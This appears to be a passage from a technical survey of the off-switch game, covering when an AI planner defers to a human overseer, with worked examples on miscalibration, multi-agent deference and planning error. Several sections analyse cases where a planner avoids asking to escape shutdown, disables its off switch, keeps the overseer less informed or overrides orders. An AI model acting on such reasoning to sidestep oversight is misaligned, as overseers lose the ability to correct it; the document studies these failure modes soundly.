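$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

*C* is the event that the human corrects the robot by overriding what it would have done on its own. A correction is a switch-off if μ is positive, because the robot would have acted, and permission to go ahead if μ is negative, because it would have stopped. The term |μ|Pr(*C*) is the expected loss from these corrections if they were unrelated to the action's actual value.

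The other term is the benefit of corrections that respond to the facts. π′(*U*) is the slope of the human's behaviour, meaning how much the probability of approval rises when the action gets slightly better. The average slope times the variance of the robot's belief equals the covariance from before. The payment belief isn't normal, but its Δ of 4.6 splits in the same way, into 5.12 for the link between verdict and value minus 2 × 0.26 for the refusals. If the average slope is negative, so that the human tends to block better actions more often, asking can't be the best choice.

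For a noisily rational human, the average slope is *E*[π(1 − π)]/β. It is small when β is large, because her answers then depend little on *U*, and when she nearly always gives the same answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the unfavourable case with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

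Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact boundary for this case. With a normal belief and a noisily rational human, asking is at least as good as the alternatives if and only if

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The proof starts with positive μ, where the robot compares asking with acting. The advantage of asking is the average of −*U*/(1 + *e*<sup>*U*/β</sup>), which is the product of *e*<sup>−*U*/2β</sup> and a function that takes opposite values at *U* and −*U*. Multiplying a normal curve by *e*<sup>−*U*/2β</sup> rescales it and shifts it to the left by σ²/2β. When μ = σ²/2β, the shifted curve is centred at zero, so positive and negative values cancel and the robot is indifferent. The case of negative μ follows by symmetry.

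With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the robot therefore asks only if β is at most 0.5. Doubling the standard deviation raises the limit to 2. The payment belief has mean 2 and variance 256, so the formula gives a limit of 64, and the exact calculation for the two possible batches gives about the same. A reviewer with β = 64 approves 54% of sound batches and 39% of faulty ones, so when a wrong payment costs 30, the planner will ask even a reviewer who makes many errors.

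### Any belief and any pattern of error

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the planner's choice does not depend on the convenient assumptions of normal distributions and noisy rationality. The human has only two possible answers, so any error amounts to choosing the worse one. The paper therefore models a fallible human as a player who is rational with some probability and otherwise wants the exact opposite. Five numbers then determine the planner's best move: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, the probability that the human judges a good action correctly, and the probability that the human judges a bad one correctly.

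Their printed theorem and its proof disagree on one term, and the condition they derive for acting can never hold, but the right comparison takes only a few lines. Write "gain" for the average benefit of a good action and "loss" for the average harm of a bad one. The robot's options are worth

- acting: P(good) × gain − P(bad) × loss
- asking: P(good) × P(right | good) × gain − P(bad) × P(wrong | bad) × loss

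Subtracting one from the other, acting beats asking when

$$P(\text{good})\,P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{good})\times\text{gain} \;>\; P(\text{bad})\,P(\text{right}\mid\text{bad})\times\text{loss}$$

The left side is the value the human would lose by blocking good actions, and the right side is the harm she would prevent by blocking bad ones. In the payment example, the planner should send the batch without asking if 8 times the share of sound batches she refuses is more than 6 times the share of faulty batches she catches. If she judges both kinds of batch with the same accuracy *r*, the threshold is again 4/7.

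Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a reviewer is worth consulting. A reviewer who catches every faulty batch but also refuses 70% of the sound ones is right only 44% of the time, yet asking this reviewer is worth 2.4, more than the 2 from acting without asking. A reviewer who approves 95% of all batches without looking at any is right 77% of the time, because most batches are sound. Asking this reviewer is worth only 1.9, so the planner would do better to act.

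### A planner with no doubts

If the robot is certain what the action is worth, asking is optimal only if the human never gets that case wrong. For example, if a payment planner is certain that a batch is sound, sending it is worth 10. If the reviewer approves 90% of sound batches, asking is worth 9 on average.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, tested this with planners that learn people's preferences from data. The human first sends the robot a list of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses the list to estimate the human's utility function and then decides whether to carry out a new option, keep the status quo or defer. The human sometimes picks the worse of two options, mostly when the two are close in value.

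Each of the 1,000 simulations used a randomly drawn utility function and 30 noisy human choices. One type of robot kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, and it never deferred. This result was guaranteed, because a planner that acts on a point estimate behaves as if it had no doubts. Three other types kept a probability distribution over utility functions, calculated with different degrees of precision. All three sometimes deferred, and the differences between them were relatively small, which suggests that even a rough measure of uncertainty is enough to produce deference. However, these robots had an easier task than real ones, because they knew how noisy the human's choices were and the distribution from which the simulation drew the utility functions.

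In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot more doubtful than the evidence warranted led it to ask more but lowered the value it produced, so designers can't simply add doubt. People may also answer inconsistently for reasons other than carelessness. In a follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider people who can't rank two options because they value them in different ways. If forced to choose, such a person may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. The robot would treat this as noise and see less reason to consult them. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that the options are incomparable.

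In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects more generally that an AI agent might not value learning, in which case the argument from free information gives it no reason to ask. Even an agent that values learning may not be certain that it will learn what people actually prefer.

### When asking has a price

The theorem for a rational human shows that asking never does worse than the alternatives, but only because it assumes that asking doesn't itself reduce the payoff. If a review reduces the payoff by *c*, the planner asks only when Δ is greater than *c*. The payment planner with a 90% accurate reviewer would ask if *c* were below 4.6. The robot whose belief has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 would act without asking if *c* were just 0.1. A robot with no doubts wouldn't ask for any *c* above zero, even if the human were perfectly rational.

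Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for communicating. That would keep the planner asking, but a planner that ignores the demands on a reviewer's time will ask about trivial matters. The alternative is to account for that time and accept that the planner will sometimes act on its own. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to an assistant that must decide whether to ask a user what a request means. It fixes a model of how the user behaves, including that the user answers when asked, which turns the assistance game into a POMDP. The resulting behaviour is optimal only relative to that model.

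### When there is more than one decision

Being switched off costs nothing extra in a one-round game, because the robot has nothing left to do. Over several rounds it means losing every later opportunity. Suppose a refusal shuts the payment planner down for good instead of just blocking one batch. The reviewer has accuracy 0.9, so each request has a 26% chance of ending the planner's work. Working backwards from the final batch, and assuming the planner makes the best choice at each later step, its options are worth the following:

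| Batches left | Ask about this one | Send this one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.60 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 11.48 | 8.60 |
| 3 | 15.10 | 13.48 |
| 4 | 17.77 | 17.10 |
| 5 | 19.75 | 19.77 |

With five or more batches left, the planner stops asking the reviewer, even though its beliefs are correct and its objective matches the reviewer's. It stops because the reviewer can't reject a batch without also giving up the planner's future work. If the reviewer could reject one batch and let the planner continue, asking would be best every time and five batches would be worth 33.

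Repeated decisions also create other ways to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about *U*. If the robot could learn about *U* another way, it might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself whether to act. *The Oversight Game* also models decisions over time, but it focuses on when to use a limited supply of human oversight, and its agent does not need to be uncertain about what people want.

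### When the planner knows things the overseer doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows and also knows *U*. Real planners often have information that their overseers lack. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such cases the human and robot may do better if the robot sometimes acts without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational and both have the same goal.

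Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, which is either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

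| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human must judge by her version alone. On 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code, while the human still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0. This plan is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. If asked about legacy code, the human would block it on 1.0, where it works, and allow it on 2.0, where it fails. She reasons correctly from what she knows, but the assistant knows her answer will be wrong.

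Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that it never needs to ask if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can move a game further from the first case.

In another version of the file example, the system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is of type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely:

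| Human's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time and for her to approve only on 2.0, which gives a payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she can see the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which she refuses only on 1.0. The code then runs in every case except the one worth −5, and the payoff rises to 8/6 = 4/3. This plan requires the assistant not to ask about type A, so that she can infer from a request that the code is type B. If the assistant always asked, the payoff would be only 7/6, even with the full number visible.

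Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less, and so can letting it send messages if it can't send everything it knows. For any limit on the number of possible messages, Garber and colleagues construct a game in which allowing one more possible message takes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking. But if both sides play the best pair of policies, more information or communication never lowers the payoff.

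That condition is demanding. Finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. For a repeated assistance game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods by which the human and assistant earn, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of what the best joint policies would earn. It also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. Garber and colleagues also show that when a human doesn't consider what a request implies about the assistant's information, giving her more information can lower the payoff, which can give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

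Garber and colleagues see reason to worry about an assistant that skips a question even when skipping it is better for the human, because a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, perhaps including being asked. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### When several planners share an overseer

Two planners that would each ask the overseer if alone may both act when together. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two AI agents are each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either agent. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each agent's belief about its own campaign is normal with mean 0.48, and its belief about the other's campaign has mean −0.48. All standard deviations are 1, and the manager is noisily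 rational with β = 1. These values put the limit for deference at 0.5, just above 0.48, so either agent would ask if it were alone.

The table gives what each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first:

| | Second agent acts | Second agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **First agent asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The first agent does better by acting, whichever of these the second agent chooses. The second agent predicts this and also acts, since 0.10 is better than 0.03. By their own estimates, both would be better off if both asked. But each sees a risk that if it asks, the manager will run only the other campaign, which that agent expects to lose money.

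These agents hold opposite beliefs about the same campaigns, so at least one of them is wrong. But the problem can also arise when agents agree. Suppose both believe that each campaign has a mean value of 0.4 and that running both adds a bonus of 0.15. Either agent alone would ask. But if one agent expects the other to act, adding its own campaign has a mean value of 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, so it acts too. Both acting is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

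If the values of the campaigns add up, with no bonus or shared budget, the problem disappears, because the second agent's choice adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options and can't change which is best. Agrawal and colleagues prove that deference carries over from single agents to groups of any size in this case, but that even small departures from additivity can break the result. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had earlier shown that designers can induce deference in some games with several agents by choosing what the agents believe about the game and the human's rationality. They showed this only for particular cases, such as two agents with identical beliefs and two actions each.

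## What does a miscalibrated belief about overseers cost?

The results on deference mostly assumed a planner that knows how reliable its overseer is. Suppose instead that its model has the right form, a single accuracy *r* for every batch, but the wrong number in it. In the payment example, asking is worth 14*r* − 6 and sending the batch without asking is worth 2. The planner therefore asks whenever it believes that *r* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. What it earns depends on the true *r*:

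| True *r* | Believed *r* | Planner's choice | Value earned | Best available | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | act | 2 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | ask | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | ask | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0 |

In the last row, the planner expects 3.8 from asking and gets 6.6, but it still makes the right choice. A wrong belief hurts the planner only if it puts the planner on the wrong side of the threshold. The planner then loses |14*r* − 8| at the true *r*, however wrong the belief was. If the reviewer's true *r* is 0.9, the planner loses 4.6 whether it believes *r* is 0.5 or 0.1. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) derives the same result for an agent that decides, question by question, whether to consult another agent or reason alone. Picking the worse option lowers expected accuracy by exactly the gap between the two true accuracies, so a wrong choice hardly matters when they are nearly equal.

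The two harmful errors cause losses in different ways. The planner that wrongly distrusts a reviewer who is right 90% of the time acts without that reviewer. It loses 5.4 on average by sending out faulty batches the reviewer would have caught, and gains only 0.8 from sound batches the reviewer would have refused. The planner that wrongly trusts a coin-flipping reviewer loses 4 on average from sound batches the reviewer refuses, and saves 3 from faulty ones the reviewer happens to stop.

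Which error is worse depends on the stakes. If a faulty batch lost 100 instead of 30, sending without asking would be worth −12, so dropping the batch would be the better alternative to asking. Asking would be worth 28*r* − 20, which is better than dropping the batch only when *r* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Trusting the coin-flipper would lose 6, more than the 5.2 lost by distrusting the 90% reviewer. Believing *r* is 0.7 when it is 0.9, which was harmless at the lower stakes, would also lose 5.2.

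*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how accurate an agent's model of its teammates must be before using the model helps. This threshold was higher when mistakes did more harm. In a foraging game, it rose from 0.32 to 0.64 as the penalty for a wrong action went from 0 to 1. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, it rose from 0.62 when the team had five lives to 0.85 when it had one.

### From one decision to many

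Because decision thresholds vary, a belief that is harmless in one decision may be harmful in another. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the rest, when the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. The average error is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not makes the same choices they would with corrected forecasts, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the truth. Someone whose threshold is 30% takes an umbrella every day, but with corrected forecasts would leave it at home on the days when the chance of rain is 20%.

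Hu and Wu measure miscalibration by the most a decision-maker could lose by not correcting the forecasts, in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that this worst-case loss is at least the square of the average error and at most twice the average error. If the average error is 0.1, the worst-case loss is between 0.01 and 0.2.

A planner that deals with many different overseers faces a similar problem even if the payoffs never change. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study an agent that either acts on its own prediction or escalates to a human. Escalating has a fixed labour cost, and acting on a wrong prediction costs more. They prove that if the agent's estimate of its accuracy has a constant bias, the expected cost over many cases rises with the size of the bias. They model the agent's beliefs about its own accuracy, but the argument also applies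 to beliefs about a reviewer.

Suppose the payment planner meets reviewers whose accuracies are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If it underrates every reviewer by *b*, it fails to ask those with accuracies between 4/7 and 4/7 + *b*. For *b* up to 3/7, the average loss per batch is

$$\int_{4/7}^{4/7+b} 2\,(14r-8)\,dr = 14b^2$$

where the 2 is the density of reviewers. A bias of 0.1 costs 0.14 per batch and a bias of 0.2 costs 0.56. Doubling the bias quadruples the cost because it changes twice as many decisions and the average changed decision matters twice as much. Overrating reviewers never costs more than 0.07 per batch in this population. The only reviewers the planner should avoid have accuracies between 0.5 and 0.57, and asking one of them loses at most 1.

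An average over many situations can hide errors like these. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight language models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they escalated. The tasks included predicting hotel cancellations, loan approvals and whether readers would find a comment toxic. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

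Correct probabilities do not guarantee correct choices either. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven language models 324 scenarios in which they could rely on, check or help fallible partners. The rules fixed every probability and cost, so the best action was computable. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 of 32 scenarios where checking wasn't worth the fee. In one of these scenarios, a test that cost 0.30 reduced later losses by only 0.046. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped the check in eight of 42 scenarios where checking was worthwhile. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose optimally at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

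For 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also supplied the exact probabilities that a perfect Bayesian would assign to the partners' states. With these probabilities, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Some of the losses in the benchmark must therefore come from how the models used their beliefs.

A planner may suspect that its belief is off without knowing in which direction. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider a treatment whose benefit to a sick patient is 19 times its harm to a healthy one. If predicted risks were perfectly calibrated, a doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 5%. They argue that, without perfect calibration, it can still make sense to treat a patient with a predicted risk of 4%, because the doctor would lose more by underestimating the risk than by overestimating it. If the prediction could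 be off by 10 percentage points, the true risk is anywhere from 0% to 14%. Measured in units of the harm to a healthy patient, treating loses at most 1 and not treating loses up to 1.8.

The same reasoning can favour consulting a reviewer who seems slightly too unreliable to be worth asking. Suppose the payment planner believes *r* = 0.55, could be off by 0.2, and knows that no reviewer is worse than a coin flip. The true *r* is then between 0.5 and 0.75. Asking loses at most 1, but acting without asking could lose 2.5.

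### How much doubt should a designer build in?

A planner can also be miscalibrated about how well it knows the value of its action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated the problem of programming a robot for a customer the designer has never met. The value of the robot's action is normally distributed across customers, and the designer knows this distribution from, say, market research. Each customer gives the robot a noisy signal of what the action is worth to her. The designer can make the robot less certain of the action's value by programming it to treat these signals as noisier than they are.

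The robot produced the most value when its belief was as spread out as the true posterior, calculated with the actual noise level. When its belief was more spread out than that, the robot asked more but produced less value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

A simple example shows both losses. If a noisily rational human has β = 1 and an action has an expected value of 1, the robot should ask only if the variance of its belief is at least 2, according to the boundary that Agrawal and colleagues derived for normally distributed beliefs.

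| True standard deviation | Stated standard deviation | Value of acting | Value of asking | Robot's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 | ask | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.21 | act | 0.21 |

The trade-off got worse in the simulation when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot that discounts what the customer tells it is also worse at identifying the action she would like best. With more options, it can lose more by proposing the wrong one. The customer can reject a bad proposal by switching the robot off, but that doesn't show the robot what to propose instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that incentives for oversight may therefore become harder to maintain as decisions become more complex, but their simulation covers only a single round with normal distributions.

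### How errors build up over many steps

In a longer plan, each prediction starts from the outcome of the one before, so small errors can add up. The standard result on this is the *simulation lemma*, which limits how far a planner's estimate of a plan's value can be from the truth. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it, the lemma compares the real process with the planner's model under these assumptions:

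- Both have the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and the next state depends only on the current state and action.
- The reward at each step is between 0 and 1.
- In every state, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε<sub>*T*</sub>, adding up the differences over all possible next states.
- In every state, the model's expected reward is off by at most ε<sub>*R*</sub>.

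Then for any fixed policy and starting state, the true value *V* and the model's value *V̂* satisfy

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of the plan, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The effect of errors about rewards grows in proportion to this length, but the effect of errors about what happens next grows with its square.

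To prove the lemma, let *D* be the largest gap between true and predicted value in any state. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, so the gap has three sources:

1. The immediate reward is off by at most ε<sub>*R*</sub>.
2. The model puts the wrong weights on the next states. Whatever probability it wrongly adds to some states it takes from others, so it misplaces at most ε<sub>*T*</sub>/2. Values range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so after discounting this contributes at most γε<sub>*T*</sub>/(2(1 − γ)).
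3. The model's values for the next states are themselves off by at most *D*, which contributes at most γ*D*.

Therefore *D* is at most ε<sub>*R*</sub> + γε<sub>*T*</sub>/(2(1 − γ)) + γ*D*. Subtracting γ*D* from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

For a plan of exactly *H* steps without discounting, the same argument gives a bound of ε<sub>*R*</sub>*H* + ε<sub>*T*</sub>*H*(*H* − 1)/4. Suppose the planner has the rewards right but puts the overseer's probability of approval 0.05 too low at every step. Its probability of refusal is then 0.05 too high, so ε<sub>*T*</sub> is 0.1:

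| Steps | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma's bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 20 | 9.50 | 7.17 |
| 50 | 50 | 61.25 | 31.54 |

At 50 steps the lemma allows an error larger than the highest possible value, so the bound is no longer useful. The proof overcounts because it treats another 5% of the full probability as misplaced at every step, including in futures the model has already got wrong. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the model and the real process still share. After *t* steps the shared probability is at least (1 − ε<sub>*T*</sub>/2)<sup>*t*</sup>, which gives the smaller bound in the last column.

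Their bound is the smallest that holds in general, because some cases reach it exactly. Suppose a project yields a reward of 1 per step for as long as the overseer lets it run, and the overseer never stops it. If the planner believes that each step carries a 5% risk of permanent shutdown, it expects a total reward of about 12.8 over 20 steps, when the true value is 20. It would therefore choose a way of working that avoids the overseer if that yielded 13, and would lose 7 by doing so.

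The lemma compares the true and predicted values of a single plan. A planner also uses its model to choose the plan, which can double the loss. Lobel and Parr note that the chosen plan's predicted value must be at least as high as that of the truly best plan. The chosen plan therefore falls short of the best plan's true value by at most the amount the model underestimates the best plan plus the amount it overestimates the chosen one. Each of these errors can be as large as the lemma's bound.

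Requiring the model to be nearly right in *every* state is a strong condition. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version for models learned from data, which uses the average error on the behaviour that produced the data, plus a term for how far the new plan departs from that behaviour. A planner that has learned about its reviewer from routine batches can therefore be much less sure about a plan that submits unusual batches.

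Planners often respond by looking less far ahead. The survey links the quadratic growth in error to methods that use a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how far a planner looked ahead on four simulated control tasks while keeping its learned model fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, performance on three tasks was 9% to 86% lower than at the planner's usual setting. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts an earlier finding that intermediate horizons work best and that the best horizon gets longer as the model improves. The planner in *HaM-World* also replanned from the real state after every action, which keeps prediction errors from building up beyond the chosen horizon. Replanning helps less after an irreversible action, such as a payment that nobody can recall.

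### The optimizer's curse

Even if a planner overestimates plans as often as it underestimates them, it will tend to choose a plan that it overrates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for any decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate.

Let μ<sub>*k*</sub> be the true value of option *k* and *V<sub>k</sub>* an estimate that is correct on average. Let *i* be the option with the highest estimate and *j* the option that is truly best. Then

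$$\mu_i - V_i \;\le\; \mu_j - V_i \;\le\; \mu_j - V_j$$

The first step holds because *j* is truly best, and the second because *i* has the highest estimate. The right-hand side is zero on average because the estimate for *j* is unbiased. So, on average, the chosen option is no better than its estimate, and it is usually worse.

If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2.04. The effect is weaker if the options' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives revised figures for three equally spaced options. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average (the original paper gave 0.22). When they are three standard deviations apart,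 the average disappointment is 0.07.

Suppose the payment planner can choose among several reviewers who are all right 75% of the time, so that asking any of them is worth 4.5. Its estimate of each reviewer's accuracy is either 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability and independently of the others. It therefore values asking each one at 5.9 or 3.1, which is correct on average. It could also run an automatic check that needs no reviewer and that it knows to be worth 5. The check is the better plan, but the planner will use a reviewer if it overrates at least one of them:

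| Reviewers available | Probability of choosing a reviewer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.50 |

With ten reviewers instead of one, the planner has more chances to find an estimate that is too high, even though its estimates are no less accurate. The same can happen when a planner chooses when to submit a request or how to word it, if it has a separate estimate of the overseer's reaction to each option. In a search tree, the planner repeats this selection at every node where it moves, because it takes the maximum over estimated values each time.

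The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior and rank the options by their posterior means. If true values are normally distributed with mean *m* and variance τ², and the estimates have independent normal errors with variance *s*², the posterior mean for option *k* is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(V_k - m)$$

Replacing each estimate with its posterior mean pulls it towards the prior mean, and pulls noisier estimates further. The chosen plan then does not fall short of its estimated value on average, because the posterior mean is the average true value given the estimates, and the planner chooses using only those estimates.

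In the example the reviewers are all equally good, so τ is 0. A planner that knew this would value asking any of them at 4.5 and would run the automatic check instead. Now suppose the value of asking is normally distributed across reviewers with a standard deviation of 1.4, equivalent to 0.1 in accuracy. If the errors in the planner's estimates are also normal with a standard deviation of 1.4, the planner should reduce an estimate of 5.9 to 5.2 and still ask the reviewer. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2.8, it should reduce the estimate to 4.78 and run the check.

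The correction depends on the prior being right. Suppose the planner keeps its prior mean of 4.5 and the larger error, but the company's reviewers are right 90% of the time on average, so asking is typically worth 6.6. An estimate of 6.6 for one reviewer would shrink to 4.92. The planner would then run the check instead of asking and lose 1.6, even though its original estimate was correct.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found the same weakness in simulations. Full Bayesian shrinkage did as well as any method could when the prior was correct. As the true effects moved away from the assumed prior mean, it did worse and the raw estimates did better. A hybrid method that shrinks less beat the raw estimates throughout, but did worse than full shrinkage when the prior was nearly right.

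The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, which is likely false when a planner uses the same human model to predict every reviewer. If that model overrates all reviewers by 0.1, every estimate of the value of asking is 1.4 too high. If the planner uses the average of these estimates as its prior mean, that mean is also 1.4 too high, so shrinking the estimates towards it removes none of the shared error.

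## What happens when the human model leaves something out?

A planner that has the wrong accuracy for its reviewer could be given the right one, but some reviewers can't be described by a single accuracy. Suppose the payment reviewer approves nearly everything, passing 98% of sound batches and catching only 10% of faulty ones. Suppose also that a batch is now faulty with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2. Sending it without asking is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the planner has to choose between asking and dropping the batch.

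Its model of the reviewer still has a single parameter, the accuracy *r*. She is right about 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 71.6% of batches, and the planner knows this figure exactly. It values asking at 7*r* − 9(1 − *r*), which is 16*r* − 9, or +2.46. The true value is −1.24:

| | Planner's model (*r* = 0.716) | Actual reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and approved | 50.1% of batches | 68.6% |
| Faulty and approved | 8.5% | 27.0% |
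| Value of asking | +2.46 | −1.24 |

The planner's model has the correct overall error rate for the reviewer but assumes she is equally likely to err on both kinds of batch. In fact, nearly all her errors are the more harmful kind, so the planner asks her about the batch when it should drop it.

Setting *r* to 0.485 would give the right value for asking, and the planner would then drop the batch. But the same setting leads to the wrong choice when the share of faulty batches returns to 0.2. Asking this reviewer is then worth 2.44 and sending outright is worth 2, while a planner with *r* = 0.485 would value asking at 0.79 and send the batch. The model needs a separate accuracy for each kind of batch.

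The planner could at least discover that something is wrong. For every value of *r*, its model predicts that the reviewer approves at most 70% of batches, but she approves 95.6%. A planner that only adjusts *r* will not make this comparison.

### When inferring preferences beats obeying orders

Here the gap in the model made the planner rely on its overseer too much. It can also make a planner rely on her too little, as Milli and colleagues found for a robot that takes orders. In each round of their model, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else. Both receive the same reward, which is a weighted sum of the action's features:

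$$R(a) = \theta \cdot \phi(a)$$

The list φ(*a*) contains the action's features, such as its speed and cost, and the weights θ measure how much the human cares about each feature. She knows θ, but the robot has to infer it from her orders. She is noisily rational, so she sometimes orders the wrong thing. In the general version, called a *supervision POMDP*, the robot's actions also change the situation for later rounds. Most of the results are for a simpler version with independent rounds, where the robot has no reason to experiment.

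Milli and colleagues measure *obedience*, the probability that the robot follows an order, and the *autonomy advantage*, how much more reward the robot earns on average than it would by following every order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero.

If the robot's model is right, the best policy never has a negative advantage over blind obedience. The robot can always take the ordered action, and it departs from the order only when another action has a higher expected reward given every order so far. Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot can find the best action using only the mean of its belief about θ. This policy is the same as blind obedience only if the human is perfectly rational.

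The robot gains by pooling evidence from many orders. If someone picks the better of two routes 80% of the time, then after enough orders the robot can work out which route she would prefer and correct the other 20%. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is optimal. The gain is therefore largest with humans who err most, although the robot learns more slowly from them because their orders are noisier.

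### The wrong level of noise

The robot needs a value for β, the parameter for how noisy the human's choices are. Whether a wrong value matters depends on how the robot estimates θ.

One method is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the θ that makes the observed orders most probable and uses no prior. The probability of an order *o* is proportional to exp(θ · φ(*o*)/β), so θ and β appear only as the ratio θ/β. If the robot assumes a β twice the true value, its estimate of θ doubles. This doubles every action's reward without changing how the actions rank. Milli and colleagues conclude that the robot therefore acts as it would have with the right β.

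The Bayes-optimal robot doesn't have this protection, because β determines how much weight it gives an order relative to its prior. Suppose a robot is 80% sure that someone prefers option A to option B by one unit of reward, and 20% sure of the reverse. She orders B. With β = 0.5, the robot's probability that she prefers B rises to 65%, and it obeys. With β = 1, the probability rises only to 40%, and it overrides her. A maximum-likelihood robot choosing between the same two hypotheses would obey in both cases.

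Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to consider methods other than the theoretically optimal one. But their result covers only a human who is noisily rational with one fixed β. If she is more careful in the morning than in the afternoon, no single rescaling of θ corrects the error, and the proof no longer applies.

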